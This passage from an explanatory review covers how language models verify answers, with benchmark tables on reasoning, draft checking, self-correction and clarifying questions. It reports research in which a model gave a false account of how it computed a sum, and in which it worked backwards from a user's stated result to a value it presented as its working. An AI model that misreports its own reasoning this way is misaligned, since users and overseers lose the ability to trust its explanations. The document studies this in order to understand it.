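| Grid: reading what is in view | 2.8% → 1.1% | 3.7% → 1.7% | – |
| Grid: predicting what will happen | 19.7% → 24.0% | 20.1% → 25.2% | – |
| Chess: all questions | 39.7% → 19.8% | 33.3% → 24.7% | 48.3% → 0.3% |
| Terminal: all questions | 20.8% → 13.8% | – | 13.6% → 5.1% |

Reasoning greatly reduced errors in chess, where the model has to work through moves, and in the long terminal records. By default, models without reasoning had only 256 tokens for their answer, so they had little room to work anything out. But in the grid worlds, both Claude models became worse at predicting consequences, such as the spread of a flood, when they used reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning gave them more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps.

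The terminal test also included about 100 questions whose correct answer was "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 gave a definite answer to 23% of them at its medium reasoning setting. It did worse on these questions at the low, medium and highest settings than with no reasoning, but better at the second-highest setting, where it got 84% right. With so few questions, a handful of answers could change how the settings rank. There is no sign that more reasoning steadily makes the model better at abstaining, even though reasoning makes it much more accurate overall.

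Two other tests found limits to reasoning. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), three Claude models and a Qwen model rated sources with impossible statistics almost the same as sources with valid figures, with or without reasoning. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones when they lack the relevant knowledge. But more reasoning did not make this worse, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. The models' training may therefore matter more than how long they reason. The comparison between reasoning lengths is uncertain because many of the longer reasoning texts hit the token limit before the model had finished.

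Reasoning can also talk a model out of a correct answer. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares the answers of Qwen3 models to general-knowledge questions with reasoning on and off. Let r₁₀ be the share of questions that a model gets right directly but wrong after reasoning, and r₀₁ the share where the opposite happens:

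change in accuracy = r₀₁ − r₁₀

A model can therefore become more accurate on average and still get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. These errors are hard for users to spot because the wrong answer comes with an argument for it.

Senthil Kumar's comparison is the most controlled from 2026 on instruction-following, but it covers only open models, so it does not show whether the leading commercial models still follow exact rules less often when they reason.

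### Whether the written check is the one performed

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be false. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got 95. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The researchers traced the computation and found that the network had combined two routes, one that estimated the sum at roughly 92 and another that worked out that it ends in 5. Working written before the answer can also mislead. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, a value it had reached by working backwards from the 4. In an easier problem, it did compute the square root it wrote down.

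These examples show that a line such as "Magellan was Portuguese, so he doesn't qualify" doesn't prove that the model excluded him because of his origin. The line can still improve the list, because it is part of the model's input when it writes the names. The examples don't show how often written checks are false, because they are single cases from an older model without a trained reasoning mode, and the tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of prompts.

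## Checking a draft before the user sees it

A system can check a model's complete answer before the user sees it. If the user asked for a list of explorers from Spain, for example, the system can check whether each explorer in the draft is from Spain. This check takes time, and a faulty one can replace a good answer with a worse one.

### Recovering the request from the answer

If an answer fits a request, somebody who reads only the answer should be able to guess the request. A system can use this to choose among several candidate answers. With x for the request and y for a candidate, it picks the candidate with the highest score:

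score(y) = log p(y | x) + λ × log p(x | y)

The first term measures how probable the answer is given the request, as in ordinary generation. The second measures how probable the request is given the answer, according to a model that predicts requests from answers. λ sets the weight of the second term.

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, developed this kind of score for chatbots. Their model ranked "I don't know" above "My name is Robert" as a reply to "what is your name", because "I don't know" is fairly probable after almost any message. They therefore subtracted a penalty, μ × log p(y), for replies that are common in general. By Bayes' rule, log p(y) equals log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(x | y), and log p(x) is the same for every candidate. Substituting this and dropping log p(x) gives:

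(1 − μ) × log p(y | x) + μ × log p(x | y)

Dividing by 1 − μ gives the first formula, with λ = μ / (1 − μ). "I don't know" now scores too low to be chosen, because you can infer almost nothing from it about which question came before.

The reverse model needs a finished reply, so the system writes several candidates and then reorders them. On Twitter conversations, this raised BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human replies, from 4.3 to 5.2. Crowd workers also preferred the reordered replies by a modest margin, although their instructions favoured replies specific to the message, which the method selects for. On film dialogue the gain was smaller (1.3 to 1.4), because most candidates were bland and reordering cannot add a better one.

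*Pragmatically Informative Text Generation* (Shen, Fried and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to missing content. Its system described restaurants from a list of attributes. For one cheap riverside coffee shop with English food and a top rating, the ordinary model wrote only that it was family friendly and near the river. The reverse model could not recover the price, food or rating from that sentence, so the system chose a candidate that mentioned all three. Across the test, the chosen descriptions mentioned each type of attribute more often than the ordinary ones. BLEU rose from 66.5 to 68.6, whereas combining two ordinary models gave 65.9, so the benefit did not come simply from using a second model.

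For the explorers, suppose a model writes two candidate lists. Both contain Elcano and Urdaneta, but the first adds Magellan and the second adds Martín Ignacio de Loyola, a Spanish friar who travelled around the world in the 1580s. The probabilities below are made up:

| | List with Magellan | List with Loyola |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer given the request | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Probability of the request given the answer | 0.01 | 0.10 |
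| Score with λ = 0 | −3.9 | −5.3 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | −6.2 | −6.4 |
| Score with λ = 1 | −8.5 | −7.6 |

Magellan is more famous, so ordinary generation is more likely to produce the first list. But a reader of that list would probably guess that the user had asked for any explorers who sailed around the world. The second list makes it easier to guess that the user wanted explorers from Spain, and it scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.6.

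The score is a poor check on facts, because the reverse model could infer the request from three invented Spanish names just as well as from three real ones. The score is also unreliable if the answer opens with "Here are three explorers from Spain", because the reverse model can copy the request from that heading without using the names.

### Round trips in current systems

Newer systems often have a model reconstruct the request from the output, then compare the reconstruction with the original. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) used this method in *InterrogateLLM* to detect factual hallucinations. For example, they asked models for the cast of a film, then had a model reconstruct the question from the answer five times. They converted the questions into lists of numbers and measured how similar the reconstructions were, on average, to the original. A wrong cast tends to suggest a different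 film, so they treated low similarity as a sign of hallucination.

For Llama-2-7B's answers about films, the method reached a ROC AUC of 0.87 when three models reconstructed the question, compared with 0.82 for a method that checks an answer against other answers from the same model. For GPT-3's answers about the author and year of a book, it reached only 0.71. An author may publish several books in a year, so even a correct author and year may not identify the book in the question.

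*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a check on whether a model's output matches the user's intent. Programmers increasingly use models to turn English requests into formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. Software can then prove that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification matches the request. If the request is to sort a list and the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

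The tool, also called claimcheck, works in two steps:

1. One model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request.
2. A second model compares the translation with the request and reports any difference in meaning.

In one case, the request was to remove the front element of a list. The first model's English translation of the code described a list with all elements except the last. The second model could then compare two English sentences that plainly disagreed, instead of comparing a sentence with a line of code that had one wrong index.

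Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. A third of the specifications had been rewritten without changing their meaning, so a judge could not score well just by spotting edits. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications accepted and the percentage of faulty ones flagged, so guessing would score 50.

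| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares request and specification | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, with the specification also shown to the judge | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because claimcheck's judge has the same list. Most of the remaining gain came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88% of faulty specifications, while the single model with the list caught 96%, so a developer who cares most about catching errors might prefer the simpler method.

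When the researchers showed the translator the user's request, the share of faulty specifications caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, presumably because the translation began to echo the request.

Stronger judges gained less. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91 to 95 in a single call, and claimcheck came within a point of Gemini's score with the list. That test used the weaker version of claimcheck, in which the judge also sees the specification, so the better version might have helped more. Amster and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Mathesis, a 2025 study of Lean statements that models had written, in which a round trip had an F1 score of 0.65 and a direct comparison 0.85. Most faults in the claimcheck test were planted, and in Isabelle 92% of them reversed the meaning, so the test may not reflect the subtler errors that models make.

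Round trips can also miss errors that both directions share, as *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) warns. For example, if both models treat Magellan as Spanish, the second will recover "from Spain" from a list that includes him. The comparison between the original and reconstructed requests can fail too. *VeriTrans* (2026) measures how much their wording overlaps and acknowledges that this does not test whether the formal version means the same as the request. "From Spain" and "not from Spain" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) therefore compares the two requests clause by clause, in both directions.

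Evidence from translation between human languages is mixed. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites a study of 52 users in which translating a text back raised their confidence but not the quality of their translations. It also cites a study of physicians in which back-translation exposed a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did.

### Drafting, questioning and rewriting

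A draft check can also break an answer into claims and test them one at a time. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had one model, Llama 65B, carry out every step:

1. Write a draft.
2. Read the request and the draft, and write questions that would expose errors.
3. Answer the questions.
4. Rewrite the draft in the light of the answers.

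For the explorers, step 2 might produce "Where was Magellan born?" and step 3 "Portugal". In the paper's example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born.

The researchers varied what the model's prompt contained in step 3. In the simplest version, the model wrote the questions and answers in one pass, with the draft in the prompt. In the separated version, it answered each question in a new prompt that contained neither the draft nor the other answers. For biographies, they also tried an extra step in which the model compared each answer with the draft.

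| Task and measure | Draft | Draft in view | Separate answers | Separate answers and explicit comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People of a given profession born in a given city, correct names | 17% | 29% | 32% | – |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, correct names | 12% | 15% | 22% | – |
| Fact questions with several answers, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies, supported facts | 56% | 61% | 64% | 71% |

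Answering the questions without the draft in the prompt helped on every task. A model tends to continue text consistently, so it is more likely to repeat an error such as "Hillary Clinton, born in New York" when the prompt contains it. An intermediate version that answered all the questions together, without the draft, did best on the first task (36%), so removing the draft seems to matter more than giving each question its own prompt.

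Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions when the model answered them separately (22% compared with 19% on the Wikipedia lists). In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggested, so "Where was Magellan born?" is safer than "Was Magellan born in Spain?".

Dhuliawala and colleagues report that only about 17% of the names in the first task's drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. These figures measure different things, since a model can know where Clinton was born and still put her in the wrong list. But the difference explains how a model can correct itself without new information. The model has to search its memory by birthplace to name politicians from New York, but it needs only one fact to check a politician already on the list.

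The corrected lists were also much shorter. The drafts averaged 0.59 correct and 2.95 wrong names per question, and the best version averaged 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong. It removed most of the errors but also about a third of the correct names, leaving about one name per question when the user wanted several. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct content. Multiplying the number of facts by the share supported gives roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts before the check, and 8.8 and 3.5 after it.

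Each list task had only about 55 questions, and Llama 65B had not been trained to follow instructions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that the method may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering, where the model lacks current information. The paper therefore combines the method with document retrieval.

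Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues also introduced in 2023, uses a less structured review. The model comments on its own draft, revises it and repeats. In one test, the text was supposed to include all of 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision seemed to help a great deal. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the requirement to include every concept was clear only in the review prompt, not in the original one.

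In a repeat of the test on GPT-3.5 with the original prompt, revision raised the share of concepts included from 53% to 61%. When the first prompt stated the requirement, revision lowered the share from 82% to 75%. The review had helped mainly by supplying information about the user's intent that the original prompt lacked.

### Checkers outside the model

A developer can add a checker with different training or information instead of relying on the model to review its own draft. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys several kinds. In one, the model writes several answers and a separately trained verifier picks the best. The verifier may choose badly, but it can't make an answer worse because it doesn't rewrite anything. If each answer has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others, at least one of four will be right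 94% of the time. In practice, samples from one model often share a mistake. If a user asks for a list without Magellan and every sample includes him, the verifier has no correct answer to pick.

Where the answer should express a known set of data, a system can test whether each follows from the other. van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, explains a version by Dušek and Kasner. Suppose the data describe a restaurant that is Italian and has low prices:

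| Generated description | Follows from the data? | Do the data follow from it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affordable Italian restaurant | Yes | Yes | Match |
| An Italian restaurant | Yes | No | Omission |
| An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant | No | Yes | Hallucination |
| An affordable Norwegian restaurant | No | No | Both |

The omission test detects the same kind of missing content as Shen and colleagues' reverse model, but it also detects additions. It depends on a model that can judge whether one statement follows from another, which van Deemter points out is hard when the language is vague. If the data give a temperature above 22 °C, it is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows.

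The method also applies fully only when the answer should contain everything in the data. A summary has to follow from its source, but it doesn't have to imply everything in the source. With an open request, even a correct answer may not follow from the input. For example, "name three explorers from Spain" does not imply that Elcano was one.

Search tools can supply facts that neither the model nor the request contains. Kamoi and colleagues describe systems such as RARR, which uses a web search to find mistakes in a draft, and CRITIC, which can also run code. They conclude that correction works well when the outside information is reliable. But RARR did not search before writing the draft, so its results do not show that checking afterwards is better than searching first. Running code, however, has to come after the draft because the program must be written first.

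### When a model reviews its own work

The main objection to draft checks concerns those without outside help. Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
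| GPT-4-Turbo, school mathematics | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-2-70B, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies had found that revision improved scores on the same tests, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This kept the models from changing right answers, so revision could only help. When Huang and colleagues also used the correct answers this way, GPT-4's score in mathematics rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without them, the models often failed to identify which of their answers needed revising.

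Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the wording of the review prompt. In one example, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. They also tried more neutral wordings, but no wording improved accuracy. When they told GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy in mathematics fell by only half a point after one review. The GPT-4 tests had 200 questions each, so GPT-4's four-point drop after one review means eight fewer correct answers.

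Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research up to May 2024 and reached a similar conclusion. They found no convincing evidence that models can correct themselves on general tasks when the feedback comes only from prompting the same model. Models can usually revise an answer if someone reliably identifies the error, so the difficulty lies in finding it. Kamoi and colleagues treat Chain-of-Verification as an exception because its list questions break down into parts that are easier to check than to produce. This also limits how far its results apply, since an argument or a calculation may not divide into separate checks as easily as a list of explorers does.

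### Newer models and training for self-correction

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct themselves because they don't know the right answer or because they don't use what they know. Tsui inserted the same error either into the model's own reply or into the user's message. After the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, one model corrected the sum. After the same sentence appeared in its own reply, it simply ended the reply. Tsui calls the relative loss the blind spot:

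blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply / share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025.

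These results favour a separate review over waiting for the model to correct itself as it writes. But the two conditions differ in more than who the error is attributed to, since the model continues its own reply in one and begins a new reply in the other. The models also hadn't made the inserted errors themselves. When Tsui presented errors that models had made as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models would therefore miss most of the errors they make themselves, even if the draft were attributed to somebody else.

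Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report more optimistic results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that open models often corrected them in the same reply, even without training in long reasoning. A model may recover more easily from an error in the middle of a calculation than from one in a finished answer, because it still has steps to write.

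Training can reduce the blind spot. Tsui found that typical collections of example answers contain almost no corrections, but those written by reasoning models contain many. Training on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. By comparison, many of the methods in Kamoi and colleagues' survey used more than 100,000 examples. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% without any training, which suggests that the models could already make many of these corrections.

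However, every item in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so a model that revised everything would never lose points for changing correct answers to wrong ones, which was the main problem in Huang and colleagues' tests.

### The arithmetic of a check

Whether a check helps depends on how often it spoils good answers as well as how often it repairs bad ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 200 are wrong. A checker flags 70% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the good ones, which makes 140 and 80. Revision repairs 60% of the flagged wrong drafts, or 84, and spoils 25% of the flagged good ones, or 20. The number of errors falls from 200 to 136:

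errors afterwards = W − (W × d × r) + (G × f × s) = 200 − 84 + 20 = 136

W and G are the numbers of wrong and good drafts, d and f are the shares of each that the checker flags, r is the share of flagged wrong drafts that revision repairs, and s is the share of flagged good drafts that it spoils. The check is useful only if W × d × r is larger than G × f × s. The next table changes one part of the example at a time:

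| Situation | Errors before | Repaired | Spoiled | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 84 | 20 | 136 |
| Checker has the correct answers and makes no mistakes | 200 | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| Checker flags 42% of good drafts | 200 | 84 | 84 | 200 |
| Checker flags 30% of all drafts at random | 200 | 36 | 60 | 224 |
| Only 50 drafts are wrong to begin with | 50 | 21 | 24 | 53 |

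The last row shows why a check that helps a weak model can harm a strong one. At these rates, the check breaks even when about 5.6% of first drafts are wrong. Below that, so many drafts are already good that even rare false alarms outweigh the repairs. This may be part of why GPT-4 got worse in mathematics, where only 4.5% of its first answers were wrong. It does not explain why Llama-2 also got worse, since many of its first answers were wrong.

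A developer can lower the risk by raising the checker's threshold for flagging a draft, or by having the model revise only when the checker identifies a specific error. In the explorers example, the model can use "Magellan was born in Portugal" to correct its answer, while "this answer may be wrong" could lead it to replace Elcano.

In the original example, 1,000 checks and 220 revisions remove 64 errors, or about 19 extra model calls per error removed. Chain-of-Verification needs more calls per draft. With ten questions, separate answers and an explicit comparison for each, it uses 23 prompts instead of one. A system can run many of these at the same time, but drafting, questioning, answering, comparing and rewriting still have to happen in order. The user also can't read the answer as the model writes it. If a draft takes 10 seconds, a check 5 and a revision 10, most users wait 15 seconds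 and those with flagged drafts wait 25.

The extra calls might help more if they were used to generate independent answers and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared this kind of vote with a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 on school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With nine answers each, the debate reached 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. However, voting works only when answers are short enough to match, and if most of them are based on the same misreading of the request, the vote will select that misreading.

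### Checks on facts and checks on intent

A system can use a record of the voyage to check that Elcano brought the fleet home, but it also needs the request to decide whether he belongs in the list. The two checks can overlap. In the Chain-of-Verification test that asked for people born in a given city, naming someone born elsewhere was a factual error and also failed to meet the request. The biography test checked only facts, since "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name asks for little else. InterrogateLLM compares questions, but Yehuda and colleagues graded it on whether the answers were true.

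Few studies measure whether checking a draft brings the answer closer to what the user wanted. Shen and colleagues counted missing attributes, and Huang and colleagues counted missing concepts. Amster and colleagues measured how well claimcheck detects a mismatch, but not whether a model can then repair it. Hao and colleagues present CONSTRAINT SCORE as a way to grade answers, though its list of failed constraints could also guide a revision.

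All of these measures start from written requirements. None of the tests had the person who made a request judge the revised answer.

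## Asking the user when the request is unclear

Suppose a user tells an assistant to move Wednesday's meeting forward two days. Some people would mean Monday and others Friday. If the assistant reads the request as Friday, it can restate the request, make a plan and review the result, but these steps only check the result against its own reading. They will confirm Friday even if the user meant Monday. A second model might prefer Monday, but neither model can tell from the wording which day the user meant. The assistant has to guess or ask unless it has other information that could resolve the ambiguity, such as a calendar that shows the user abroad on Monday.

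### When a question is worth asking

A question takes up the user's time, so an assistant should ask only if the expected gain from the reply exceeds that cost. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the gain from a question as:

gain = E[ max E(U(y) | reply) ] − max E(U(y))

U(y) is the value of outcome y to the user, E is the expected value given what the assistant knows, and each maximum is over the possible outcomes. The assistant calculates the value of its best choice after each possible reply, averages these values over the replies, and subtracts the value of its best choice without asking.

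For the meeting, suppose the right day is worth 10 points to the user and the wrong day costs 20, because people turn up to an empty room. The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the user means Friday. If it picks Friday without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A clear reply guarantees 10, so the gain from asking is 6. The next table varies the numbers:

| Chance that the user means Friday | Cost of the wrong day | Value without asking | Value after a reply | Gain from asking |
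|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 98% | 20 | 9.4 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

If the user loses 1 point by answering a question, the assistant should ask in the first and third cases but not in the second. Asking about the meeting's topic would not help in any of these cases, because the answer would not change the choice of day.

The rule works well only if the assistant's probabilities are accurate. An assistant that wrongly gives Friday a 98% probability will not ask, and models are often bad at estimating their own chances of success.

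### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often give their requirements over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested how models cope with this. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, into pieces. A language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house and only later gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value.

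Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces, one message at a time, than when it arrived complete. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 97% to 73% on programming and from 93% to 46% on database queries. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95% of their performance with the complete instruction. The pieces contained nearly all the necessary information, so the loss came from receiving them one at a time.

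The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own answers. On programming and mathematics, scores averaged 31 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because a conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct, and a correct first attempt may therefore count as late just because nothing follows it.

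Simple remedies helped only somewhat. Repeating all the earlier pieces of the request at every turn improved performance by 15% to 20%, but warning the model that the request might be incomplete improved it by only about 1%. The two reasoning models in the test lost about as much performance as the others.

The loss persists in newer models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated four of the tasks with the pieces in a more natural order. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 91% with complete instructions and 49% when the instructions came in pieces, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 95% to 61%. They argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem alone, because the user's words leave out information. Missing information explains a wrong early answer, but not a wrong final one, since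 by then the user has supplied every piece. When Liu and colleagues had another model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, GPT-5.2's average rose to 73%, so the conversation must have already contained much of the missing information.

Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to imitate their own behaviour on complete requests and to wait to answer until they had enough information. It concludes that this kind of training can largely close the gap. In document-search systems, however, some of the loss comes from how the question is worded. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that some of these systems lose much of their accuracy when the question is reworded as a set of clues, even in a single message.

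The most recent results vary by task. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), splitting a task over several turns lowered accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across eight models. But GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 were at least 85% accurate on programming in every multi-turn condition. Accuracy fell more on databases, mathematics and choosing actions.

### Learning which questions to ask

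In these conversations, the simulated user kept supplying information even if the model asked nothing. M R and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3-8B, for the harder case in which the user reveals a detail only when asked. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details in each and had a language model write the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A simulated user had the full description and answered the assistant's questions. The assistant then wrote its own description of the image, which earned this reward:

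reward = hidden details recovered / all hidden details

If the request left out four details and the final description included three of them, the reward was 0.75. The researchers compared the trained model with the same model before training:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden details recovered, simulated users | 28% | 78% |
| Hidden details recovered without asking | 15% | 14% |
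| Questions that real users answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Improvement in the description, real users | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Improvement in the image, real users | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Time per image, real users | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

In the first row, the model could ask one question per hidden detail. Training made no difference when the model couldn't ask, so the gain came from better questions, not better guesses. Improvement with real users is measured as the increase in similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. These increases are small, but about twice as large as before training.

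The 76 real users each looked at a photograph, wrote a request for it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. After training, the assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote more in total even though they answered fewer questions. The assistant always had another question ready, so the study tested which questions it asked, not whether it could tell when to ask.

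The simulated tests suggest that the trained models could not tell very well when to stop asking questions. When they could choose when to stop, they usually asked too few questions, and the share of details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when they had to ask one question per detail. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any point. With impatient users, this version did no better than the one trained with patient users (it recovered 66% of details, compared with 69%).

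### Asking before a long task

A misunderstanding costs more when the user waits half an hour for the result. Deep research systems search the web for that long before they write a report. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to question the user first. They removed constraints from detailed research requests and had a simulated user reveal them in reply to suitable questions. The table shows the overall quality scores of the reports:

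| Research system | No questions | The system's own questions | IntentRL's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | – | 45.3 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | – | 42.1 |

IntentRL used nine rounds, and training favoured one question per round. Scores rose between three and nine rounds and fell at twelve.

The gains probably overstate the benefit to a real user. Luo and colleagues took some of the hidden intents from the criteria they later used to grade the reports, so the simulated user's replies revealed some of those criteria. A test with profiles of real users and unshortened requests avoids much of this problem. In that test, IntentRL's questions raised the personalization score for Qwen's reports from 5.7 to 6.2, while Qwen's own questions lowered it to 4.6.

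Most questions still missed what the user wanted. About 36% of IntentRL's questions matched a hidden intent, and together they covered about 27% of the intents. For OpenAI's built-in questions, the figures were 11% and 7%. The paper defines these two measures the other way round. They are swapped here because coverage should rise with the number of questions, and only the second measure does.

### The order of the questions

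*Prism* (Liao, Liao and Zhao, 2026) trains models to work out which clarifying questions depend on the answers to others. For example, a user planning a trip can't sensibly choose activities before choosing a destination. The model puts independent questions into one table for the user to fill in and leaves dependent questions for the next turn. An agent called XAgent then carries out the clarified request.

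The next table compares Prism with three earlier methods on requests whose parts depend on one another. All four methods used the same underlying Mistral model. The number of questions is the average number of turns multiplied by the average number of questions per turn.

| Method | Turns | Questions | Rate of conflicts between questions | Faithfulness of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0 | – | 39.7 |
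| Mistral-Interact | 5.6 | 7.6 | 39.5% | 38.2 |
| ITIU | 1.9 | 5.4 | 53.0% | 43.1 |
| CollabLLM | 6.4 | 12.1 | 34.5% | 42.9 |
| Prism | 1.6 | 5.2 | 12.5% | 48.1 |

Prism asked the fewest questions and had the most faithful results, though its questions covered only 58% of what users wanted in these requests. Mistral-Interact did slightly worse than asking no questions. The comparison is approximate because the first three measures come from one collection of requests and the faithfulness scores come from a mix of three.

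In one study, 20 participants needed 35% less time with Prism than with Mistral-Interact. Recordings of brain activity also suggested less mental effort. But the participants seem to have used the four systems in the same order, starting with Prism, so tiredness could explain some of the difference.

### When a question makes the answer worse

A model must also use the reply correctly. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees, but the customer had expected a credit card payment at the end of the month. To test for such unstated goals, Sikes and Sreedharan gave models planning puzzles with some of the user's goals missing, along with the plan the user had in mind, which contained clues to those goals.

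None of the models asked a question on its own. The prompt told them to name the user's goals, though, which hardly invites questions. When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask first, Gemma-4-26B averaged two questions and Qwen3.5-27B four. Another language model, which knew all the goals, played the user. The table shows the percentage of puzzles in which the model named every goal and added none:

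| Type of puzzle | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Serving snacks | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Delivering packages | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Planetary rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Satellites | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Average | 18 | 24 | 29 | 24 |

Asking questions helped Gemma a lot at stacking blocks, but its results on the other puzzles changed by four points or less. Qwen also improved at stacking blocks, but it got clearly worse on three of the other types and stayed about the same on satellites. After asking, the share of answers with an invented goal rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. The simulated user caused some of the trouble. It sometimes listed every goal, which made the task too easy, and sometimes gave false information. Sikes and Sreedharan did not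 count how often this happened, so the results don't show how often the replies were misleading and how often the models misused good ones.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adding a clarification that didn't change the task lowered accuracy by a further 4.4 percentage points, and all eight models got worse. A needless question can therefore make the answer worse as well as annoy the user.

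Needless questions are also hard to define. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a benchmark that labels each point in a conversation by whether the model has enough information to answer. Eight people reviewed the labels and found that some details treated as essential only confirmed what anyone would assume. A model that followed the original labels would have asked about those details.

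### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users answer more questions than people do. The real users in M R and colleagues' study typically answered three questions per image, whereas IntentRL worked best with nine rounds. People may be more patient when they expect a long report than when they want a picture, but Luo and colleagues did not test this with real users.

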